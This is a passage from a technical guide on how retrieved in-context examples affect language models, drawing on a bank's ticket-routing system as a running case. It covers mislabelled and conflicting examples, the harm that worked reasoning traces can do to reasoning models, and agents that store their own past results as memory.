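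Jiao and colleagues conclude that the model first encodes both rules and chooses between them late. They link each phase to a kind of attention head. *Vulnerability heads*, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend mainly to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. *Susceptible heads*, mostly in the late layers, are those whose support for the right rule over the wrong one drops most when a wrong example appears.

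To test whether these heads cause errors, they switched off 5, 8 or 10 of them at a time. The table shows the best of the three results for each model, as a relative change in accuracy on prompts with a wrong example:

| Model | Vulnerability heads off | Susceptible heads off | Random heads off (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
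| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

Switching off random heads always lowered accuracy, so the gains from switching off the chosen heads are good evidence that those heads contribute to the errors. The headline gain of over 10% is less impressive because it is relative (an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 66%) and only two of the four models reached it, each at its best setting. The susceptible heads seem to have a general role. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 heads, and across the models, switching off the heads found with made-up words improved arithmetic by 3.8% on average.

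A bank that rents its model can't switch off attention heads. It could use the model's uncertainty to detect conflicts, but the signal is weak. Qwen3-4B's average uncertainty about its next word rose from 0.095 to 0.116 when one example was wrong. The standard deviation was about 0.02 in both conditions, so many prompts with a conflict would be hard to tell from prompts without one by this measure.

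### Missing labels, wrong labels and a single rival

The bank's model can usually predict the answer to some extent without any examples. Bodner's single-prompt experiments are closer to this situation, because Jev, the study's main decision model, can already do most of the classification without help.

A wrong label removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for another. To separate these effects, Bodner took 1,057 texts whose prompts contained exactly three examples of the right class, along with examples of other classes. Some or all of the three were then deleted, given wrong labels from different classes, or all given the same wrong label. This is how often Jev chose the right class:

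| Correct examples changed | Deleted (%) | Different wrong labels (%) | Same wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| One | 93.5 | 91.1 | – |
| Two | 89.8 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Three | 75.9 | 48.3 | 28.1 |

On average, deleting examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less than giving them different wrong labels. Giving them the same wrong label lowered it by 13.2 points more than giving them different ones. This additional drop, which Bodner calls the one-rival penalty, is a form of majority-label bias.

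With two examples pointing to the same wrong class and one to the right class, Jev still chose the right class 74.2% of the time, so again the majority did not decide the answer. Jev reached a similar 75.9% when all three correct examples were missing, so a single correct example roughly cancelled two wrong ones. Deleting the last correct example also lowered accuracy by 10.1 points more than deleting the second did, so one good match helps a lot and further ones add much less.

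Jev's prior knowledge probably explains why a single wrong label did much less harm here than in the arithmetic task, where the model had only the examples to go on. A wrong label may do more harm than in either case when the bank's rule is unusual. If the bank sends forgotten PINs to the fraud team and one retrieved ticket is wrongly labelled Cards, the wrong label matches what the model already expects.

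Other models also showed the one-rival penalty. On a new set of texts, it was 13.8 points for Jev and between 2.8 and 10.1 points for six other decision models. A general chat model lost 10.2 points on the one dataset it was tested on. On private data, the penalty appeared in five of the six other decision models. Bodner does not explain why the sixth, Kev-4B, did 6.7 points better when the wrong labels all agreed.

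Bodner's results for deleted and wrong labels also give a rough rule for doubtful tickets. Compared with having three correctly labelled examples, dropping one lowers the score by 1.8 points, while keeping one with a wrong label lowers it by 4.2. Dropping a doubtful example gives 93.5% whether or not its label was right, so dropping it is better when the label has more than a 43% chance of being wrong. If one clerk labelled all three and would have made the same mistake each time, the threshold falls to 29%. These figures are averages, and an example helps more than average if it shows a rule that the model doesn't know. A person should estimate the chance of error, since letting Jev decide which stored labels were doubtful brought no gain.

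### How a close match can outvote two others

Bodner describes Jev's behaviour with a formula that adds the model's prior belief to a vote among the examples. The score of class $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = a \log p_0(c) + \beta \log\Big(\varepsilon + \sum_{j:\, y_j = c} e^{\tau(\text{sim}_j - 1)}\Big)$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$ without examples. The sum covers the examples with label $c$, and $\text{sim}_j$ is the similarity of example $j$ to the new case. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps a class's probability above zero when it has no examples. Bodner fitted the four constants to 40,340 of Jev's earlier responses, which gave $a = 0.37$, $\beta = 1.92$, $\tau = 13.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0225$.

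The exponential makes close matches count for far more than distant ones. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two tickets with the right label have a similarity of 0.70 to the new ticket, and one ticket with the wrong label has a similarity of 0.95:

| Weight of each example | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2 | 1 |
| Its similarity | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| exp(10 × similarity) | about 2,190 | about 13,360 |
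| Bodner's fitted weight | 0.031 | 0.50 |

The right label wins with plain weights but loses by six to one with exponential weights, or by 16 to one with the fitted constant. Under that constant, one example outweighs two equally similar ones if its similarity is 0.05 higher, since (ln 2)/13.9 is 0.05, and outweighs seven if it is 0.14 higher. These thresholds apply to Jev and to the encoder that Bodner used, and another encoder may spread its scores more widely or narrowly.

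If models weight examples in roughly this way, counting labels is a poor check on a prompt. The bank's program could compute both the plain vote and the weighted vote, and flag the ticket when the two results are different teams. It would need to count each group of near-duplicates once, because each copy adds another vote.

Bodner applied the formula, without refitting, to the experiment with deleted and wrong labels, and it predicted some results well. It predicted that deleting the last correct example would cause a drop 11.7 points larger than deleting the second, and the observed difference was 10.1. But it predicted a one-rival penalty of 6.7 points, about half of the actual 13.2. In the formula, a second wrong example that is as similar as the first multiplies the odds of the shared wrong class by about 3.8. Jev evidently reacts more strongly than that as evidence for one rival builds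 up.

Even where the formula's predictions are good overall, they can be far off on individual datasets. For requests to a voice assistant, it predicted a one-rival penalty of 5.1 points, but the actual penalty was 22.4. For legal clauses, it predicted 13.2 and the actual penalty was 4.9. The formula is useful as a rough description of how prior knowledge and examples combine, but the bank shouldn't use it to predict accuracy on its own tickets.

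### Where the examples stand in the prompt

Bodner's prompts normally list the possible classes and put each example in the description of its class, but the examples can instead go in one block after the instruction. On Jev, placement made little difference when the labels were right, with examples raising accuracy by 7.6 points in the descriptions and 7.0 in a block. When the labels were wrong, the one-rival penalty was 13.2 points in the descriptions and 6.8 in a block. This gap remained when Bodner made the descriptions equally long and named each label only once in the block, so neither length nor repeated names can explain it.

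Moving the examples from the descriptions into a block reduced the penalty on Jev and on three of the six other models, but increased it on the other two and the chat model. Across the six, the penalty with examples inside the descriptions ranged from 15.9 points smaller than in a block to 9.0 points larger. Bodner did not repeat the comparison with a noisy database, so the bank would have to test both layouts on its own model.

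### When neither label is a mistake

So far one of the labels has been wrong. Examples can also disagree because the rule changed, because the cases differ in a way that the text leaves out, or because competent people disagree. Each cause calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | At the bank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | Ticket 212, a card question labelled Loans | Correct it or drop it |
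| A changed rule | Ticket 57 went to Cards, while newer ones go to Disputes | Relabel or remove it, or date it if the old rule still covers some cases |
| A missing detail | Tickets 415 and 671, both about late transfers | State the condition that separates them |
| A case open to judgement | One message asks to close an account and move the money | Show both labels, or pass the case to a person |

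Dates matter when two versions of a rule are valid for different cases. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from documents that change over time, uses the example of a university that raised its minimum grade average for avoiding probation from 2.0 to 2.5 after 2022. A question about 2021 needs the old figure. Similarly, if the bank leaves complaints from before March 2026 with Cards, ticket 57 is still a correct example for those complaints.

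The prompt then has to make the dates clear. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that models that already had the right answer couldn't reliably tell when a retrieved document no longer applied. Explicit marking seems to help. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), removing a marker that labelled old facts as outdated lowered the accuracy of two retrieval systems by 14 and 18 points. A third system that kept track of time lost only 4 points. These papers concern facts or documents, so they are only indirect evidence for dating examples. The bank should still write "before March 2026" next to ticket 57 and state in the instructions which rule applies now, rather than rely on the model to infer it from two dates.

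If a detail is missing, somebody has to find it. Suppose the clerks explain that Accounts handles transfers between a customer's own accounts and Transfers handles the rest. Neither ticket 415 nor ticket 671 mentions this, so no model could have inferred it from them. The bank can add a short note to each ticket and put the rule in the instructions. This helps only if the new ticket shows which kind of transfer is involved. If it doesn't, the program has to look up the transfer or the bank has to ask the customer.

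Other contradictions have no hidden detail that explains them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes persistent disagreement, even among experts, about whether one sentence follows from another, and argues that such disagreement often reflects legitimate differences rather than noise. Keeping only the majority label discards that information. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports on two models trained to find arguments with unstated parts. The model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit arguments, and the model trained on the actual split among annotators found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement, and including the split in a prompt may not bring the same benefit as training on it.

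*Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes three ways to label a prompt example that annotators disagreed on: with the majority's label, with every annotator's label, or with the share that each label received. The model has to answer in the same form as the examples. If the bank writes "Accounts 60%, Transfers 40%" next to a ticket, it will get percentages back and need a rule for choosing a team from them. That rule could send tickets with close percentages to a person.

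### Choosing examples from the two likeliest labels

A selection method can also choose examples that help the model decide between two labels. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) first prompt the model without examples to find its two most likely labels for an input. From the stored cases most similar to that input, they keep only those with one of these two labels. A stricter version keeps only the cases that the model also got wrong without examples, and the strictest keeps only those where its wrong answer was the other of the two labels.

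In one example, the message "Ok! I like making friends" is labeled love in the dataset. The model's two most likely labels for it were love and joy. Plain retrieval found four messages about friends, but only one was labeled love or joy, and the model chose joy. When all the examples were labeled love or joy, the model chose love.

The tests covered 28 emotion labels, film reviews on a five-step scale and four kinds of sexist content. The table shows average F1 scores over the three tasks for two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2, with four examples per prompt:

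| Examples | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Most similar | 45.6 | 54.6 |
| With one of the two likeliest labels | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| Also misclassified without examples | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| Also misclassified as the other likely label | 49.8 | 56.2 |

Averaged over both models and over prompts with four and eight examples, the three versions beat plain retrieval by 1.5, 2.2 and 2.6 points. Part of this gain may come from the models simply copying labels from the examples, since 44.2% of the examples had the right label for the new case under the new method, compared with 30.9% under plain retrieval.

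These examples contrast two labels, and they contradict each other only if the stored cases are alike. The method therefore supports showing both sides of a difficult boundary when the labels are right. It doesn't resolve the conflict between tickets 415 and 671, and it could make such conflicts more common by filling the prompt with tickets from Transfers and Accounts. If some labels are wrong, the method also tends to concentrate the errors on the model's main rival label, which is the most damaging pattern in Bodner's experiments. Requiring misclassified examples adds to this risk because mislabelled tickets look misclassified.

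Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the right label isn't one of the model's first two choices. This is a serious problem for the bank, because a model that hasn't seen the local rule might rank Cards and Accounts highest for a forgotten PIN, and the program would then remove every ticket that correctly went to the fraud team. The bank would do better to add the model's second choice to the retrieved labels than to filter out every label outside the model's top two.

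### Combining examples outside the prompt

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, take the examples out of the prompt altogether. Their method, COMPAS, turns each block of examples into an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. It then adds the adapters together, so the model answers with the weights

$$\theta \oplus \sum_{i} G(c_i)$$

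where $\theta$ is the original set of weights, $c_i$ a block of examples and $G$ a second network, the generator, that produces an adapter from a block. During training, the generator learns to make the adapted model, which sees only the question, give the same answers as the original model with the examples in its prompt.

The test of contradictions used Llama-3.1-8B, 16 examples and multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. For four of the examples, the same question appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Jukić and colleagues also tested ordinary wrong labels:

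| Examples | In the prompt (%) | COMPAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.5 | 72.2 |
| 12.5% wrong | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| 25% wrong | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Four contradictions | 57.9 | 68.4 |

Contradictions lowered performance by 8.6 points in the prompt and by 3.8 points with COMPAS. The drop may be smaller with COMPAS because it sums the blocks, so their position can't matter, whereas position did matter in the prompts of Jiao and colleagues.

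The adapted model may also depend less on the labels. The generator trains on questions from the same exams, and a model that has become better at the exams needs its examples less. That would help on exam questions but would be a drawback at the bank, which needs the model to follow its labels even when they are surprising. Jukić and colleagues caution that adding adapters may not suit tasks that require resolving contradictions. Adding them can reduce the effect of a wrong example, but it can't establish that one of two tickets is out of date.

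COMPAS also requires a trained generator and access to the model's weights. The contradiction test did not use retrieved examples. A bank that runs its own model could prepare one adapter per ticket in advance, then add together the adapters for the four tickets it retrieves. With one example per adapter, COMPAS scored 71.3% on clean examples, only slightly below its result with blocks of four, but nobody has shown that this approach would help with conflicting tickets.

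### Reporting a conflict instead of answering

When the examples don't settle a case, the system can decline to answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples can teach a model to do this. They gave models a question and five retrieved documents, sometimes adding a passage that supported a false answer, and told the models to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed. Some prompts also included ordinary solved questions, and others included solved cases where the right reply was "conflict".

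These are the results on one set of questions for Llama3-70B, the model that improved most:

| Examples in the prompt | Conflicts detected (%) | Questions without a conflict answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 58.5 |
| Five ordinary | 24.4 | 72.8 |
| Three ordinary and two conflicts | 35.2 | 71.0 |

Adding two examples of a conflict helped more than adding two more ordinary examples, but it lowered the score on the other questions by 1.8 points, and the model still missed almost two thirds of the conflicts. GPT-3.5 improved only from 28.7% to 31.6%. Without examples, it also reported conflicts that didn't exist on 17% of the ordinary questions in one dataset and 25% in the other, and three ordinary examples raised both rates. Llama3's rates were about 2%.

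When conflicts are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real conflicts a model detects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tickets lead to a prompt with a real conflict. A model that detects 35% of them and raises false alarms on 2% of the rest would send about 18 real conflicts and 19 ordinary tickets to a person. With a false alarm rate of 17%, it would send about 160 ordinary tickets. These models date from 2024 and were tested on conflicts between documents, so current models may do better on tickets.

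The bank's program can compare the retrieved tickets with each other without a language model, and send the new ticket to a person when two of them are very similar but name different teams, as tickets 415 and 671 do. A similar check by Ying and Thomas flagged about 6% of the queries in BANKING77. If the same share of the bank's tickets were flagged and these were spread evenly, about 22% of prompts with four examples would contain at least one flagged ticket (1 − 0.94⁴). Not all of these prompts would also contain the ticket it conflicts with, but people could still have to route a large share of new tickets. It therefore makes sense for a clerk to settle the flagged pairs in the database first, so that the program sends a person only the new tickets whose examples still disagree.

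## Using worked solutions as examples for reasoning problems

The bank's tickets so far store only the name of a team. Some customers' questions also need a calculation, and examples for those would include the working, or *reasoning trace*, as well as the answer. Besides repeating the answer of a close match (the copying effect), the model can then repeat a step or a whole method that was correct for the old case but is wrong for the new one.

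Suppose the bank charges 1% on a loan repaid early if more than a year remains, and 0.5% otherwise. In a stored case, a customer repaid £6,000 with 14 months left, so the worked solution applies 1% and gives £60. The next customer repays £6,000 with ten months left. The two messages are nearly identical, but a model that follows the stored solution will charge £60 instead of £30. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) makes the general point that questions with similar wording may need different strategies, while questions with few words in common may need the same one.

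### Good solutions that lowered accuracy

Reasoning models are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether high-quality worked solutions help such models. Their database held 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open reasoning models of the time. For each new problem, a retriever found the most similar stored problems and added them to the prompt with their solutions.

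The experiments used five open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, and two tests. AIME 2025 has 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

The examples lowered the accuracy of every model on both tests, and more examples lowered it further. On AIME, one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the drop was 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. The style of the traces doesn't explain the drop, since two of the models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's own output.

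Length may explain part of the loss with three examples. The traces retrieved for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the final answers added 751. Three examples would therefore take up more than 20,000 tokens, and the experiments allowed at most about 32,000 in total. That leaves fewer than 12,000 for the model's working, which is probably too few for some AIME problems. Length can't explain the loss with a single example, which leaves about 25,000 tokens.

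### Mistaking a similar problem for the same one

Wang and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the model treats the new problem as if it were the old one. In a chemistry case, the example ranked compounds by reaction speed, using a simple rule about how crowded each molecule is. The new question also asked for a ranking, but of substituted benzene rings. The model sorted the substituents by an equally simple rule and overlooked the halogens, which are an exception to it.

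Their main mathematical example is less convincing. The new problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model applied the same idea to the new problem and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18.

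Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the two sums must be equal. They add up to 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11. They can't differ by 11, because neither would be a whole number, or by 22, because one sum would be 7 and four different digits add up to at least 10. The model copied the step without justifying it, but the intermediate result was correct. By their account, the model also ignored the requirement that the last digit be even.

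### Failing to carry over the method

The other cause is that the model misses the useful part of the example. One AIME problem asks how many ways eight people can choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved solution turned an abstract rule into a list of forbidden pairs, and the same technique would have worked here with forbidden triplets. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which allows only nine arrangements rather than the correct 2,907.

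This case could also illustrate the first cause, since the model forbade pairs, as the example did. A physics case separates the two causes better. The example used three steps to calculate how far an unstable particle travels: it found the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened that lifetime to allow for the particle's speed, and multiplied the result by the speed. The new problem needed the same three steps, but the model left out the second and got too short a distance.

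These cases show how a model can go wrong, but Wang and colleagues did not count how often each kind of error occurred across the tests.

### Extracting the lesson before solving

Wang and colleagues describe a reasoning model's output in two stages, the trace $z$ and the answer $y$. With a new question $x$ and a set of examples $D$, the probability of both is

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

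The examples influence both stages. A simple fix is to remove the example from the prompt after the model writes its trace and before it answers, which replaces the second factor with $p(y \mid x, z)$. This did better than leaving one example in the prompt throughout, but no better than using no example. Much of the harm therefore seems to occur while the model writes the trace.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also protects the trace:

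1. The model compares the old question with the new one, without solving either.
2. It reads the old solution and writes down only the ideas that could help with the new question.
3. It solves the new question using the comparison and these ideas, with the old solution no longer in the prompt.

For the loan fee, the comparison should show that one customer has 14 months left and the other has ten. The lesson would be to check the remaining time before choosing the rate. The prompt for the last step no longer contains the £60 calculation, although the published prompts for that step still include the old question.

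An extended version then has the model look for a flaw in its trace, judge several suggested checks and revise the trace, for up to three rounds. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 in per cent, averaged over five runs. The voting columns show what happens when the model solves the problem 3 or 32 times without examples and the most common answer wins:

| Model | One answer, no example | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 32 |
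|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Insight-to-Solve beat the single answer by 4 to 6 points but beat the vote of three by only 1.3 to 2.7. On GPQA, its lead over the vote of three was 0.2 points or less. The vote is a fair comparison because both methods process the new question three times. Much of the gain over the single answer may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the example. A test with an irrelevant example in the same three steps would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

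OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the largest gain, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME, or about four more problems out of 30. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so having to write a comparison and an analysis may have helped it regardless of the example's content. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length, gained only 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

### The cost of any extra material

Even text that has nothing to do with the problem can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added material to the prompts of seven reasoning models. Some of it was random, and some was text that Gemini-2.5-Pro had written to look relevant without being useful. None of it consisted of solved examples, so the study measures the cost of distraction without the possible benefit of a worked solution. These are the results for four of the models, in per cent:

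| Model | AIME, nothing added | AIME, random document | AIME, look-alike text | GPQA, nothing added | GPQA, random document | GPQA, look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

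The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is a relative loss for one small model, averaged over 11 tests that include tool use and social bias. Losses on mathematics and science are mostly much smaller, but they also affect strong models. A retrieved solution therefore has to help enough to make up for the distraction it causes.

Lee and colleagues also grouped the added texts by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer traces, apparently because they were checking whether the text was relevant. Longer texts did not lead to longer traces. These results fit the account by Wang and colleagues, although in the table look-alike text is not consistently worse than a random document. Prompts meant to help the models find the relevant information rarely improved the results, so telling the model to ignore unhelpful examples from a bank is unlikely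 to help much.

### Where worked solutions have helped

Worked solutions became popular because they helped earlier models, mostly on problems with several steps. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later training can teach a model to write out such steps without being shown any. This fits the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that examples mainly taught stronger models how to format an answer. Cheng and colleagues also found that examples built from the answers of two advanced models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did not improve the reasoning of strong models, and concluded that such models tend to ignore the worked steps.

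Models that ignored the steps completely could not be misled by them. The difference from the losses that Wang and colleagues found may be due to their use of reasoning models or to the length of the traces.

Shorter solutions seem safer. *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) gave five reasoning models three retrieved solutions before they began to reason. The database held ordinary step-by-step solutions instead of long exploratory traces. Compared with no examples, accuracy changed by −1.1 to +2.3 points on AIME 2025 and by less than one point on two easier mathematics tests.

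Singh and colleagues had also removed every stored problem with a similarity above 0.90 to a test problem, to keep the test fair. In one such pair, both problems showed the same square and heptagon, but one asked for an angle and the other for the exterior angle. An ordinary database would keep such problems, and they are the matches most likely to mislead.

The same study found larger gains when the example came later. The model first reasons and drafts an answer. The program uses the question and the draft to find a solved problem, inserts it into the trace and prompts the model to check its work, and the cycle repeats until the token limit. These are the AIME results, in per cent:

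| Model | No examples | Three similar examples first | Random examples during reasoning | Similar examples during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.8 | 20.0 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

Random examples also helped four of the five models, so part of the gain comes from making the model continue. The rest depends on the example. Perhaps the model is less likely to confuse the example with the new problem once it has worked on the new one. The gains were much smaller for the two larger models. Singh and colleagues also warn that a close match whose solution differs in an important way can make the model stick to a confident wrong answer.

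Large numbers of worked solutions can also help. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models improved as the prompt grew to as many as 128 solutions, while models not trained for reasoning were unstable and often got worse. Going from 16 to 128 geometry solutions raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.1% and shortened its reasoning traces by 24%.

Retrieval did not produce this benefit. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, five models did worse on average when given the most similar solutions than when given the least similar ones, or a set chosen without retrieval. On BANKING77, models did better with the most similar examples than with the least similar. Chung and colleagues explain that similar bank queries usually have the same label, whereas similar mathematics problems may need different procedures. The bank can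 therefore use similarity search to route tickets but has reason to distrust it for calculations.

The order of the examples also affected accuracy. This effect grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks but was small on classification tasks. A system that retrieves many worked solutions in a different order each time may therefore be less consistent than one that retrieves many labelled tickets.

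### Stronger models

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used small models, and much stronger ones are now available. The best evidence on stronger models comes from Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. For each question, they retrieved three items from thinking traces that an older Gemini model had written for about 59,000 problems. They gave the model whole traces in some tests and 512-token pieces in others. They also had a cheap model rewrite each trace in advance as short steps, its core idea or a list of mistakes to avoid.

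The table gives accuracy in per cent on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and on GPQA Diamond. The last row is a comparison with text from GitHub, a site for sharing code:

| Retrieved material | GPT-5, AIME | gpt-oss-120b, AIME | Gemini-2.5-Flash, AIME | GPT-5, GPQA | gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 | 83.8 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Whole traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 |
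| Pieces of traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Short steps | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 87.4 | 70.7 | 80.8 |
| Core idea | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Mistakes to avoid | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Text from GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 84.8 | 68.2 | 80.8 |

The large losses from retrieved traces did not recur here. Whole traces still lowered GPT-5's score by three points on GPQA and gpt-oss-120b's by five on AIME, but they raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's by 20 points on AIME. With shorter versions of the traces, models almost always scored at least as well as they did with no examples.

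The evidence that retrieved traces help GPT-5 is weak, however. Its five-point gain on AIME from pieces of traces amounts to three problems, and unrelated text from GitHub produced the same gain. Gemini-2.5-Flash's gains are too large to dismiss this way, but they may partly reflect the 16,000-token limit on each response. On one problem, all eight of its attempts without retrieval broke off before reaching an answer. A retrieved method could usefully help the model finish within the limit without improving its reasoning.

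GPT-5's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the traces. When gpt-oss-120b wrote them for the same problems, GPT-5's accuracy on GPQA fell from 83.8% to 52.0%. The paper doesn't explain this drop. That run may have had a fault, because the same traces raised GPT-5's AIME score to 90.0%.

Other results suggest that examples neither help nor hurt strong models much. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would do better. Three fixed examples changed its accuracy by +0.2 points at low reasoning effort, −0.6 at medium and −0.7 at high. The small losses of some newer models on the logic puzzles described earlier also suggest this.

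So stronger models do not seem to suffer the severe losses that small ones did, but whole traces can still lower their scores by a few points. GPT-5, the strongest model in these tests, dates from August 2025, and none of these studies repeated the retrieval experiment on its successors.

### Choosing what to put in the prompt

A prompt for a reasoning problem should include no examples by default. If the problem depends on a local rule, the bank should first state that rule in the instructions. The loan fee rule fits in one sentence, and the arithmetic needs no demonstration.

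A full solution is worth adding when the model has to learn a format or a local procedure that is hard to state briefly. For instance, the bank may want every refund calculation set out in a particular order for its auditors. One short solution can show this, and every prompt can use the same one because the format doesn't change between customers. If the procedure varies, the program should select the example by the condition that determines the procedure, such as the time left on the loan, rather than by the wording of the message. A raw trace of several thousand tokens is the worst choice because it takes up the most room and contains the most irrelevant steps.

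An extracted lesson suits problems where past cases contain a useful method but their details are likely to mislead. The bank can extract the lesson when a new question arrives, as Insight-to-Solve does. This takes several model calls per question but lets the model note how the old and new cases differ. The bank can also rewrite its solutions in advance. Arabzadeh and colleagues paid $64.74 to rewrite their collection in all three styles, or roughly a dollar per 1,000 traces. Their rewritten versions kept the old problem's final answer, which the bank should remove because an answer such as £60 is of no use to the next customer. A clerk should also check that each lesson includes the condition on which the method depends, because "Charge 1% of the amount repaid" would be harmful without it.

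## Databases that an agent fills with its own past work

In the cases covered so far, people fill the database and the system only reads from it. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools, often writes to its database as well. After each task, it stores the request and what it did, and it retrieves these records as examples when a similar task comes up. Such a database is a form of *agent memory*.

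Suppose the bank lets an agent handle simple requests from start to finish. A customer complains that the bank charged a £5 card fee twice, and the agent refunds both charges instead of one, then stores the task in its database. When another customer reports a double charge, the retriever returns this record, the agent again refunds £10, and the database holds two records of the same mistake. After two more of these complaints, all four examples in the prompt can be wrong. A mislabelled ticket such as ticket 212 also misleads the model, but it remains a single ticket because the routing system doesn't store its own answers.

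A simple model shows how far this loop can go. Suppose that each task retrieves one record, and that the agent succeeds with probability $a$ if the record is right and $b$ if it is wrong. If the agent stores every result, the share $x$ of right records settles where

$$x = ax + b(1-x), \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

With $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.3 (invented numbers), a fixed database of correct records gives a 90% success rate, while storing every result eventually brings the rate to 75%. If a check keeps out 80% of the wrong results and none of the right ones, the rate settles at about 88%. If the check rejects right and wrong results equally often, the rate still settles at 75%. The model leaves out the main benefit of a growing database, which is that later tasks have closer matches available.

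### Storing everything or only what worked

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the loop on three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Agent | What it does | Test tasks | Records at the start | Examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer questions about health records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
| AgentDriver | Predicts a car's path over the next three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
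| CIC-IoT Agent | Names the type of a network attack | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

They compared four policies. The agent could keep its starting records and add nothing, add every finished task, add the tasks that passed a coarse check, or add those that passed a strict one. The coarse check was a language model's opinion, which for health records meant the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer and compared the result with the known answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the final number of records in brackets:

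| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Coarse check | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Strict check | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

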